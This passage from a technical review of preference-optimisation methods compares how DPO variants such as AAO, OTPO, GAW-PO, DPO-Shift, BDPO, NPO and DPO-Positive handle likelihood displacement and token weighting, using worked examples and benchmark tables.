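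ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. At a threshold of 0.95, two 200-word responses count as near-duplicates only if they share more than 190 words in order. The filter removes almost exact copies but keeps two refusals that are worded differently. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance, another measure of shared wording, did not predict displacement. So this filter is probably better at removing redundant data than at preventing displacement.

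The score for constructive coping, averaged over two models, rose from 3.0 to 4.1 on the hardest of the three tasks. In blind comparisons of 100 pairs, an expert preferred the DPO output 84 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash 79 times. These results support the pipeline as a whole but don't isolate the contribution of either filter.

### What is lost by discarding similar pairs

Filtering out near-duplicates can remove some of the most informative pairs in mathematics and programming. Suppose two 200-word solutions differ only in one number, which makes one of them wrong. Their ROUGE-L score is 0.995, so the filter would drop the pair even though it isolates the error. If the losing solution also used a different method, format and length, it would be unclear from the label which difference mattered.

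The refusal experiment is a poor guide to how much useful information filtering can lose. When both responses were refusals, choosing the winner at random gave similar results, so the discarded labels contained little useful information. A label that separates a correct program from an incorrect one contains more, especially if a test can verify it. SP²DPO's raters might give such a pair a high magnitude and confidence, while a CHES filter might discard it.

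Keeping these pairs is risky too, because probability displaced from a correct solution usually goes to wrong ones. The risk may depend on where the error occurs. In the analysis by Yuan and colleagues, shared tokens lose probability only after the first difference between the responses. An error in the final token has no shared text after it, while an early error may have a lot. In both cases, the two responses may have almost identical average hidden embeddings and so a normalised CHES score near zero. A filter that keeps only pairs with strongly negative scores would then discard both pairs, although the late error is much less risky.

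It therefore makes sense to check whether the difference between two similar responses matters before dropping the pair. If both are equally good, dropping it loses little. If a test or a reliable judge confirms that one contains a decisive error, developers could keep the pair and add a supervised term, which prevented the fall in refusals without discarding any data. They could also pair the correct solution with a less similar wrong one, but the label would then isolate the error less precisely.

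## Weighting tokens that the two responses share

When two nearly identical responses differ by a decisive error, a single weight for the whole pair cannot separate the error from the correct text around it. For example, a shop has 2 boxes of 6 pens, sells 5 and charges £3 for each of the rest, and the task is to find what the remaining pens are worth.

- Winning response: 2 × 6 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7. 7 × 3 = 21.
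- Losing response: 2 × 6 = 12. 12 − 2 = 10. 10 × 3 = 30.

The losing response subtracts 2 instead of 5. Everything after that follows correctly from the mistake.

| Part of the losing response | Correct, given the text before it? | Direct effect of standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 = 12. 12 − | Yes | None, because the identical opening of the winning response cancels it |
| 2 | No | Lowers its probability |
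| = 10 | Yes | Lowers its probability |
| 10 × 3 = 30 | Yes | Lowers its probability |

DPO therefore discourages the model from writing "10" after "12 − 2 =", even though 10 is the correct answer. Halving the pair's weight would halve this damage, but it would also halve the useful training against the wrong "2".

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a similar problem in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that score above the group's average. They made one update per maths question and measured how much more likely the correct answers became. The gains were smallest when the incorrect answers were nearly right, or gave the right result in the wrong format. Removing all penalties on incorrect answers made the correct ones much more likely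 on many questions, but lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average performance by 1.3%. Their method, NTHR, instead reduces the penalty only on the tokens that most limit the gains for correct answers.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *PORT* that pair weights are also too coarse for noisy labels. Their method sets token weights from the ranks of the tokens' log-probabilities. Step-DPO compares two continuations from the last correct step, but a person or a strong model must first find the error. AAO, OTPO and GAW-PO calculate token weights automatically.

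### Less weight for matching tokens: AAO

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, reduce the weight of tokens that closely match one in the other response. They argue that DPO's opposing signals for these tokens confuse training and contribute little to learning the preference.

The argument is weakest where the signals cancel completely, as they do for "2 × 6 = 12. 12 −", because giving both copies zero weight leaves the update unchanged. AAO can help only with shared tokens that come after the first difference between the responses, such as "× 3 =", because their contexts differ. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis of gradient entanglement, these are the tokens that lose probability. Li, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory needs more rigorous work.

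AAO compares input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the model takes any context into account. For each token, it finds the highest cosine similarity with any token in the other response and rescales it to a score S between 0 and 1. (The published formula rescales each token by its own range, which would give every token a score of 1. The accompanying text describes rescaling over all the token pairs, which avoids this.) The weight is

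w = (1 − S)², if S > a

w = 1, if S is between b and a

w = 1 + S, if S < b

A small network sets the thresholds a and b during training. The table uses a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the fixed values that Dutulescu and colleagues chose when they tested AAO.

| Similarity S | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 |

The third rule gives the largest boost to tokens whose similarity is just below the threshold, and no extra weight to the most distinctive tokens, which have a similarity of 0. This conflicts with the paper's description of the rule as emphasising the tokens that best reveal the preference.

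A bigger problem is that input embeddings don't depend on context. As Dutulescu and colleagues point out, a wrong number counts as shared if it appears anywhere in the winning response. In the pen example, the wrong "2" matches the "2" in "2 × 6", so AAO removes the penalty on the only mistaken token. Raising the probability of "5" at that position still makes "2" less likely, but only indirectly.

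AAO adds just 0.4% to training time. Li, Yin and colleagues tested it on four models, with the following win rates:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | DPO with random weights | SimPO | AAO | Arena-Hard: DPO → AAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 22.5% | 19.1% | 27.5% | 28.4% | 26.0% → 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.9% | 36.4% | 47.5% | 48.1% | 29.6% → 42.7% |
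| Mistral 7B base | 20.5% | 17.7% | 24.4% | 25.0% | 8.1% → 13.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 30.1% | 35.9% | 36.7% | 17.0% → 24.2% |

AAO beat DPO throughout, but its lead over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 was always less than a point. Random weights did worse than DPO, so the choice of weights matters. However, if the random weights differed between the two copies of a shared opening, the copies would not have cancelled, which would have added noise that AAO avoids.

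AAO's gains may not come entirely from the token weights. The network that sets the thresholds has its own loss, which includes a term for raising the winning response's log-probability. If that term also updates the language model, as the paper's description suggests, AAO includes some supervised training on winning responses. Such training can prevent likelihood displacement without token weights.

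Li, Yin and colleagues also report that AAO reduces the squeezing effect. But they describe DPO as lowering the probability of the most likely token and raising the probabilities of other tokens, which is the reverse of the effect that Ren and Sutherland named.

### More weight for matching tokens: OTPO

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, make the opposite choice. They reason, by analogy with majority voting, that content in both responses probably addresses the question, while content in only one may be a digression. In their example, both responses name Paris as the capital of France, then one mentions the city's art and the other its writers. Their method, OTPO, gives the tokens of "The capital of France is Paris" weights above 1.5 and those of the digressions weights below 0.7.

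Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, like moving earth from one set of piles to another. In OTPO, the piles are the tokens of the two responses, and the cost Mᵢⱼ is the distance between the model's last-layer hidden states for winning token i and losing token j. The method chooses the amounts Γᵢⱼ to move between them:

minimise Σ Γᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ + ε₁ · Σ Γᵢⱼ · log Γᵢⱼ + ε₂ · [KL(row sums, 1) + KL(column sums, 1)]

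The first term favours moving weight between similar tokens. The second spreads the weight out, and the third keeps each token's total near 1, its weight in standard DPO. The transport is "unbalanced" because the totals may differ from 1, with a penalty, which allows for responses of different lengths. The weight of a token in the winning response is its row sum, and the weight of a token in the losing response is its column sum.

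OTPO then rescales the weights so that each response's total equals the length of the shorter one. If the winning response has 100 tokens and the losing one 200, both get a total of 100, whereas DPO gives them 100 and 200. In an ablation with Llama 3 8B Instruct, this rescaling accounts for most of OTPO's improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Token weights | Total weight of each response | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
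|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (standard DPO) | Its own length | 48.1% | 51.5% |
| Optimal transport | Its own length | 48.5% | 52.1% |
| Uniform | The shorter length | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| Optimal transport (OTPO) | The shorter length | 53.4% | 47.6% |

Equal totals raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.5 to 4.9 points, while transport weights raised it by only 0.4 to 0.8. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that shared content should get more weight. Equal totals also made the answers about 17% shorter, which probably explains why the raw win rate fell.

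In a summarisation test, OTPO's win rate against the starting model was 8.6 points higher than that of the next-best method. But the researchers counted every summary of more than 48 words as a loss, so some of this lead may reflect length rather than content.

Training with OTPO on UltraFeedback also lowered the Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 75.6% to 70.5%. Standard DPO lowered it only to 75.0%. Accuracy also fell with two other methods that reduce the influence of the longer response, to 70.4% and 71.7%, so the transport weights may not be the cause. On another dataset, HelpSteer2, OTPO raised accuracy slightly, to 76.0%.

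An independent comparison of OTPO and DPO gave mixed results. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, used each method to train a base and an instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On AlpacaEval 2, OTPO's length-controlled win rates were 1.4 and 2.2 points higher than DPO's. On Arena-Hard, OTPO scored 7.8 points higher than DPO with the base model but 1.4 points lower with the instruction-tuned model.

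### Which choice is right?

The difference between AAO's and OTPO's weights on a shared opening matters less than it appears, because the opening's two copies cancel whenever they have equal weights. But OTPO's weights must add up to a fixed total. Suppose two 100-token responses share their first 50 tokens. If those tokens have a weight of 1.5 under OTPO, the rest can average only 0.5. The extra weight on the opening has almost no effect, while the update from the differing half shrinks. Under AAO, most of that half would have a weight of 1 or more.

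The methods also define a match differently. AAO matches a token with the same or a similar token anywhere in the other response. OTPO compares hidden states, which depend on context, so it can match two different tokens that play the same role. It might match the wrong "2" with the correct "5" and give both a high weight, which would emphasise the error that AAO misses.

OTPO is less suitable when the losing response is worse because it adds something irrelevant or false. Such text has no counterpart in the winning response, so OTPO weakens the penalty on it, while AAO keeps the penalty. The majority-voting argument has a related flaw, because content that both responses contain cannot explain why a judge preferred one of them, even though their agreement may show which content is relevant.

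A fair test would keep the similarity measure and total weight fixed and change only whether similar tokens get more weight or less. It should include pairs with a known wrong token and pairs with a known digression. Neither paper reports such a test, and their scores are not comparable because the training data and judges differed.

Huang and colleagues introduced a different method, AttentionPO, which prompts the starting model to choose the better response without showing it the label. It then weights each token by how much attention it received when the model made that choice. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, AttentionPO scored 60.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 51.3% for OTPO and 49.0% for DPO. With the base model, it scored 21.6%, lower than both OTPO and DPO.

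### Comparing the effects of tokens: GAW-PO

In unlearning, penalising a token in the losing response can also make the winning response less likely, and similarity between tokens only indirectly indicates when this will happen. GAW-PO, published by Dutulescu and colleagues in October 2026, estimates this effect from gradients. If a losing token's gradient points in the same direction as the winning response's gradient, lowering the token's probability tends to lower the winning response's probability too.

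The method has six steps:

1. Attach a small set of extra parameters, the probe, to the starting model.
2. For each pair, compute a winning direction G by adding up the gradients of the winning response's tokens. Divide each token's gradient by 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability.
3. Average these directions over the whole dataset to get G_all.
4. Compute an alignment score for each losing token t, using its gradient gₜ⁻:

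   sₜ = max(⟨gₜ⁻, G⟩, ⟨gₜ⁻, G_all⟩)

5. Convert the scores into weights, where the maximum is over all tokens in the same losing response:

   wₜ = σ(−sₜ / max|s|)

6. Train the whole model with DPO, multiplying each losing token's log-ratio by wₜ and leaving the winning tokens at a weight of 1.

The division in step 2 is needed because tokens that the model already predicts confidently have tiny gradients, so without it a few surprising tokens would determine the direction. The division multiplies the gradient of a token with a probability of 0.5 by 1, and that of a token with a probability of 0.99 by 50.

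The dataset average is meant to protect behaviour that many winning responses share, even if the pair's own winning response lacks it. For example, the winning response to the pen question doesn't include 12 − 2, but other winning responses contain correct subtractions, so the average might protect the "10" after "12 − 2 =".

Because GAW-PO takes the maximum of the two scores, a token gets a weight above 0.5 only if its gradient conflicts with both directions. The drawback is that GAW-PO protects the wrong "2" if it aligns slightly with the average, even when it conflicts strongly with its own winning response. In practice, the pair's own direction determined the score for 79% of tokens.

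### The low-rank probe and its cost

Calculating a separate gradient for every token over all 7 billion parameters would take too much compute. GAW-PO uses PiSSA, which splits each weight matrix into components and puts the largest ones, here 64, into two small matrices. The rest of the matrix stays frozen, so the model's outputs don't change. GAW-PO measures gradients only for the small matrices, which contain about 160 million parameters, and never trains them.

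Even with the probe, storing the gradients for a 500-token response would take 80 billion numbers. But GAW-PO needs only the gradients' inner products with two directions. Forward-mode differentiation computes these for every token in a response at once, with one pass per direction.

Calculating the weights for about 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, so a single run with GAW-PO takes about 2.6 times as many GPU-hours as standard DPO. The weights can be reused, so over seven runs they add only nine GPU-hours per run. However, they are calculated from the starting model and do not adapt as training changes its gradients.

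### Every losing token gets a smaller penalty

The formula divides each score by the largest absolute score, so every score lies between −1 and 1, and every weight lies between σ(−1), about 0.27, and σ(1), about 0.73. Dutulescu and colleagues describe a much wider range, from 0 to 1, with values close to 1 for tokens that conflict with the preferred behaviour.

| Normalised alignment | Weight |
|---|---|
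| 1 (strongest possible alignment) | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.62 |
| −1 (strongest possible conflict) | 0.73 |

Even the most harmful token therefore loses at least 27% of its DPO penalty, and its weight is at most 2.7 times that of the best-aligned token. One extreme score can also shrink the differences between the other tokens' weights. If the largest score in a response is 100 and the rest lie between −10 and 10, the other tokens' weights all fall between 0.475 and 0.525.

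The average weight was 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the losing response's gradient as well as redistributing it. The halving alone can prevent likelihood displacement. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, a uniform weight of 0.489 on the losing response would turn the winning response's change from −0.2 to +0.41, in units of C.

In standard DPO, the two copies of a shared opening cancel. In GAW-PO, the winning copy keeps its full weight, so if the losing copy has a weight of 0.27, 73% of the push to raise the opening's probability remains. The method therefore acts partly like supervised training on the shared text.

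### A small gain at the usual β

Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7B OLMo 3 model on its developers' preference data, filtered to single-turn English conversations. With β = 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, compared with 41.02 for DPO. The table shows the benchmarks with the largest changes, with scores averaged over three runs.

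| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO | GAW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 44.4 | 45.5 | 49.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.3 | 21.4 | 24.8 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 68.8 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.5 | 33.3 | 29.8 |
| Average of all 11 | 39.9 | 41.0 | 42.0 |

The average gain is only 0.3 points on the nine benchmarks other than BBH and LiveCodeBench. On GPQA, GAW-PO scored below both DPO and the starting model.

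The comparison is also confounded because GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's. When both methods used the higher rate in a separate experiment, they performed similarly at large values of β. The token weights may therefore explain little of the 0.97-point gain.

### When β is very small

The separate sweep over β, in which standard DPO collapsed at 0.002, gives stronger evidence for GAW-PO. GAW-PO remained stable at every β tested and did best at 0.002, where it averaged 47.82, above DPO's best result at any β. Its GPQA score at this setting was 35.0, so the weakness at β = 0.1 did not persist.

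Protecting useful text matters more at this setting, because the gap in ρ must reach 1,000 before DPO's built-in weight falls to 0.12.

To check whether the choice of tokens mattered, Dutulescu and colleagues also trained some models with a uniform weight of 0.489 on every losing token and others with random weights between 0 and 1. All three versions used β = 0.002.

| Benchmark | GAW-PO | Uniform weights | Random weights |
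|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| BBH | 67.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.0 | 68.0 | 67.9 |
| MATH | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| Average of all 11 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

Uniform weights prevented the collapse without any gradient calculations, so most of the stability comes from reducing the penalty, not from choosing which tokens to protect. Gradient-based weights added another 2.1 points on average but made almost no difference on MATH, even though the standard argument for weighting tokens uses a mostly correct calculation as its example.

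HumanEval+ accounts for more than half of the lead over uniform weights. Without it, the lead averages 1.0 point. This benchmark was also unusually sensitive to small changes in the method. When the researchers replaced the dataset average with two directions, one for each cluster of winning responses, the HumanEval+ score fell from 75.4 to 63.0, about the same as with uniform weights. With four directions, it returned to 75.6. Because the score varies so much, it is weak evidence that the gradients identify the right tokens.

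The random control is also imperfect, because its weights range from 0 to 1 and GAW-PO's only from 0.27 to 0.73. The wider spread may partly explain the control's lower score. Shuffling GAW-PO's own weights among the tokens of each losing response would be a better test, since it would change only which token gets which weight.

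## Limiting the gradient from the losing response

GAW-PO avoided collapse at a very small β largely because it roughly halved the gradient from the losing response, regardless of which tokens it protected. Multiplying that gradient by a single coefficient k can reduce it by the same amount without token weights, but the right value of k differs from pair to pair.

In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, the winning response's gradient w has norm 1, the losing response's gradient l has norm 1.5, and the cosine between them is 0.8. If an update moves the parameters by C · (w − k · l), then

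change in log π(y⁺) ≈ C · (1 − 1.2k)

change in log π(y⁻) ≈ C · (1.2 − 2.25k)

The winning response becomes more likely if k is below about 0.83, and the losing one becomes less likely if k is above about 0.53. The table gives the changes in units of C.

| k | Winning response | Losing response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard DPO) | −0.20 | −1.05 | +0.85 |
| 0.95 | −0.14 | −0.94 | +0.80 |
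| 0.8 | +0.04 | −0.60 | +0.64 |
| 0.67 | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.40 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.20 | −0.20 |

With k = 0, the model trains only on the winning response, but the log-probability of the losing response rises even more because its gradient is larger and points in a similar direction.

Whenever the inner product of the gradients is positive, both responses move the right way if

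⟨w, l⟩ / ‖l‖² < k < ‖w‖² / ⟨w, l⟩

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨w, l⟩² is at most ‖w‖² · ‖l‖², with equality only if the gradients are parallel. For any other pair, the lower limit is therefore below the upper one, so a suitable k exists. The lower limit equals the upper limit times the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, so the range of suitable k is narrow for similar responses. At a cosine of 0.99, the limits differ by only 2%. If the inner product is zero or negative, any positive k works.

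Yuan and colleagues derive a general version of these conditions and propose dividing each response's gradient by its norm. This sets k to ‖w‖/‖l‖, which always lies inside the window and is 0.67 here. However, the method requires each response's gradient norm, which ordinary training on batches does not compute.

### A fixed coefficient: DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the losing response's implicit reward by a coefficient below 1:

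loss = −log σ(β · ρ(y⁺) − k · β · ρ(y⁻))

They prove that, after one step, the winning log-probability is higher than under DPO by an amount proportional to (1 − k) · ⟨w, l⟩. However, the gap between the winning and losing log-probabilities is smaller than under DPO, by an amount proportional to (1 − k) · (‖l‖² − ⟨w, l⟩). Both results assume that the two losses give the pair the same weight, which is true at the start of training but not generally afterwards.

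The theorem shows that the winning response ends up more likely than it would under DPO, but not that its likelihood rises during training. Yang and colleagues recommend values of k close to 1, but in the example, the winning response still falls by 0.14 with k = 0.95, instead of by 0.20.

They also measured the gradients of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the test pairs, so a smaller k helps the winning response in most pairs. Their averages imply a lower limit for k of roughly 0.2, well below the 0.53 in the example. Pairs with large gradients can dominate this ratio of averages, but it suggests that k can be much smaller for many real pairs.

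After training, they scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10.

| k | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 1 (standard DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| Rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings of k, some fixed and some changing. Seven beat DPO on Llama and three beat it on Qwen, none of those three with a fixed k. These results provide little evidence that the method generally performs better than DPO.

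The effect on the winning responses was much clearer. With k = 0.95, the model's perplexity on held-out winning responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean token probability, so the model gave the average token about four times the probability it had under DPO. A small change in k can therefore have a large cumulative effect. Raising k to 1.05 made Llama produce unreadable text.

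Protecting the winning response does not always reduce the final margin. *ACPO* (2026) constrains the losing reward asymmetrically in models that process images and text. Under standard DPO, the winning response's implicit reward rose and then fell to about +2, while the losing response's fell to −25. Because the winning reward was still positive, the winning responses remained more likely than under the reference model, though less likely than at their peak. ACPO kept the winning reward near +10 and the losing reward near −20, for a margin of 30 instead of 27. The final margin can be just as large or larger even when each step adds less to it, because the loss keeps training a pair until its margin is large.

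### Balancing probabilities instead of log-probabilities: AdaDPO

*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) measures the imbalance between the two responses differently. Suppose the model gives the winning response a probability of 0.10 and the losing one 0.02. The DPO loss depends on the logarithms of these probabilities, so its derivative with respect to each is inversely proportional to that probability. The derivative for the losing response is therefore five times as large.

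As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, DPO gives the gradients of the two log-probabilities equal coefficients, so the factor of five does not mean that its parameter update favours the losing response by five to one. The factor arises because the same absolute change is proportionally larger for a smaller probability. Subtracting 0.01 from 0.02 halves it, while adding 0.01 to 0.10 raises it by only a tenth.

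AdaDPO makes the two derivatives equal by giving the winning response its own β:

β⁺ = β · π(y⁺) / π(y⁻)

The method treats the ratio as a constant when it computes gradients. In the example, β⁺ is 5β, which corresponds to k = 0.2. This is far below the window for the gradients in the entanglement example, so the losing response would become more likely.

The version used in the main experiments is milder. It replaces the ratio with

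exp(ρ(y⁺)/|y⁺| − ρ(y⁻)/|y⁻|)

and caps the result at 2, so k never falls below 0.5. This ratio is 1 at the start of training, when AdaDPO gives the same update as DPO. Its protection grows as the model separates the responses. If the model instead ranks a pair against its label, the ratio can fall below 1, which weakens the push on the winning response when the model most needs to learn it.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO and AdaDPO at 16 combinations of learning rate and β. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in 13 of the 16. Its best score was 48.3%, compared with 46.4% for DPO, a difference of about one standard error. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored slightly higher, 42.9% to 41.5%.

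With β = 0.01, raising the cap on the ratio from 2 to 2.5 lowered the win rate from 44.2% to 40.5%, and a cap of 10 lowered it to 34.9%. This is consistent with the danger of making k too small, but a higher cap also makes the updates larger, which can destabilise training. Chen and colleagues leave AdaDPO's effect on likelihood displacement to future work, so these win rates are not evidence that AdaDPO prevents displacement.

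### A limit on the losing term: BDPO

*Gradient-Gated DPO* found that, in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, DPO reduced probabilities most where they were already low. A fixed k does not address this, because it applies equally to a losing response that is still likely and one whose probability is already near zero.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, propose Bounded DPO (BDPO), which replaces the losing response's probability with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained and reference models:

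π_mix(y⁻) = λ · π(y⁻) + (1 − λ) · π₀(y⁻)

loss = −log σ(β · ρ(y⁺) − β · log[π_mix(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

Even if the trained model's probability falls to zero, the mixture keeps a share 1 − λ of the reference probability. Differentiating the loss gives an effective coefficient of

k = λt / (λt + 1 − λ), with t = π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)

The recommended setting is λ = 0.5.

| Losing probability relative to the reference model | k with λ = 0.5 |
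|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 (start of training) | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 |

The gradient from the losing response fades very quickly, because small changes in token probabilities can make a whole response ten times less likely. For a 200-token response, a fall of just over 1% in each token's probability is enough. After that, BDPO trains almost entirely on the winning response.

The coefficient is also self-correcting. In the entanglement example, k starts at 0.5, just below the window, so the losing response's probability rises slightly. If the gradients stay the same, this would increase k until the probability stops rising at about 1.14 times its reference value, slightly higher than before training.

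BDPO also limits how far the winning response's probability can fall. The argument of the sigmoid starts at zero, and it stays non-negative as long as the pair's loss never exceeds its starting value. In that case, π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) is at least π_mix(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻), which is never less than 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, the winning response's probability can therefore at most halve, which is almost no fall for a whole response.

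The drawback is that the losing response can contribute very little to the margin. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, it can contribute at most 0.07, so the winning response would have to become about 240 million times as likely to reach a margin of 2. That is possible for a long response that started with a tiny probability, but not for a short answer that the model already gives half the time.

### A penalty that fades: negative preference optimisation

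In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied how to make a model forget part of its training data, a task with losing responses but no winning ones. The usual method, gradient ascent, lowers the log-probability of that data at a constant rate and soon destroys the model's other abilities.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) drops the winning response from the DPO loss:

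loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · ρ(y))

The NPO gradient is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2 · σ(β · ρ(y)). This weight starts at 1 and falls as the response becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.24 once the log-probability has fallen by 20 and 0.04 after a fall of 40. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

DPO lacks this safeguard because its weight depends only on the gap between the two responses. If both have fallen by 40, the DPO weight is still 0.5, the same as at the start of training.

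Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a logistic regression model whose training examples barely overlap, the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. They then tested the methods on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. They trained Llama 2 7B on all the answers, then tried to make it forget some of the authors. They used a statistical test to compare the resulting model with one that had never been trained on those authors.

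When models had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with supervised training on the remaining data passed the test while largely preserving other abilities. Models trained with gradient ascent produced strings of "narr narr narr", even on questions about the authors they were meant to forget. With a heavier weight on the supervised term, NPO could make models forget 50% or even 90% of the authors.

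Raising the weight of the supervised term from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, bringing the model closer to one that had never seen the data, but a weight of 5 moved it further away. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. A fading penalty slows the damage, but training on text that the model should keep still helps.

### Adding a supervised term

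In preference training, the corresponding safeguard is a supervised term for the winning response:

loss = −log σ(m) − α · log π(y⁺)

Razin and colleagues found that adding such a term prevented the fall in refusals, though less effectively than filtering by CHES. Yuan and colleagues found that four methods with an explicit term for the winning response consistently raised its log-probability on TL;DR.

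The term strengthens the winning gradient instead of weakening the losing one, but the balance between them changes in the same way. The effective coefficient is

k = β · σ(−m) / (β · σ(−m) + α)

Since σ(−m) shrinks as the model learns the pair while α stays fixed, k falls during training. The table uses β = 0.1.

| α | k at the start | k at a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
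| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

None of these settings stays within the example's window of 0.53 to 0.83. With α = 0.005, the winning response becomes less likely at first. With α = 0.02, the losing response later starts to become more likely. With α = 1, the supervised term dominates from the first step, as Cho, Oh and colleagues also point out.

The effect of α depends on whether the supervised term is a sum or an average over tokens. For a 200-token response, α = 1 with an average is equivalent to α = 0.005 with a sum. Switching from a sum to an average while keeping α = 1 therefore raises k at the start of training from 0.05 to 0.91.

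A model can lose abilities even when the winning responses' probability stays steady. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a length-normalised version of DPO with a supervised term. The winning responses' implicit reward stayed between −0.07 and +0.05, while the losing responses' fell to −14.2. The model still lost capability on some tasks. The paper did not test training without the supervised term, so it does not show how much further the winning responses' probability would have fallen without it.

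### A penalty only below the starting point: DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. It adds a penalty only when the winning response is less likely than under the reference model:

loss = −log σ(m − a · max(0, −β · ρ(y⁺)))

Here a sets the strength of the penalty. While the winning response is at or above its reference probability, the loss is the same as DPO's. Below that point, the winning gradient's coefficient is multiplied by 1 + a, so k becomes 1/(1 + a).

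In the entanglement example, any a above 0.2 makes the winning response recover whenever it falls below the reference. It would then stay close to its starting probability, while the losing response would keep falling by about 0.81C per step, compared with 1.05C under DPO. The gap between them would grow almost as fast as under DPO. With a below 0.2, the winning response would keep falling.

Cho, Oh and colleagues object that DPO-Positive can still minimise its loss by driving the losing response's probability to zero, without making the winning response more likely. In a toy task with four possible answers per prompt, DPO-Positive kept the winning answer's probability from falling but in one case barely raised it. It also made some answers outside the preference pair more likely.

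Their test on a real model, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, was more favourable. DPO lowered the probability of both responses. DPO-Positive, BDPO and DPO with a supervised term all raised the probability of the winning response and lowered that of the losing one. BDPO and DPO-Positive stayed close to the reference model, while the supervised version moved far from it and its probability for the winning responses approached 100%.

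The researchers then trained models on full datasets and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on the maths problems in GSM8K.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with a supervised term (α = 1) | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

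BDPO scored highest in all three columns, but each result comes from a single run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so sampling error alone could explain differences of one or two points. The supervised term slightly reduced the GSM8K score, even though it raised the probability of winning responses.

### A floor under every losing token: SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a supervised term with a direct limit on how unlikely losing tokens can become. SLIME has no reference model. With Δ for the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities, its loss adds three terms:

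- −0.1 times the winning response's average log-probability
- 0.1 times the average over losing tokens of softplus(−log π(yₜ⁻) − 1.25)^2.5, where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ)
- max(0, 1.5 − Δ) · σ(−2.5 · (Δ − 1))

The second term penalises the model for making losing tokens too unlikely. The third pushes the two responses' average log-probabilities apart, but stops once they differ by 1.5. At that point, the winning response's tokens are about 4.5 times as probable as the losing one's, on a geometric average.

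The floor protects wrong tokens as well as correct ones. At Δ = 0, the second term outweighs the third for any losing token with a probability below about 1.6%, so the update directly raises that token's probability. Once Δ reaches 1.5, the third term vanishes and the second raises the probability of every losing token until the gap narrows again. This could make it hard to reduce the probability of a specific error, such as a wrong number, to a very low level.

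Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback.

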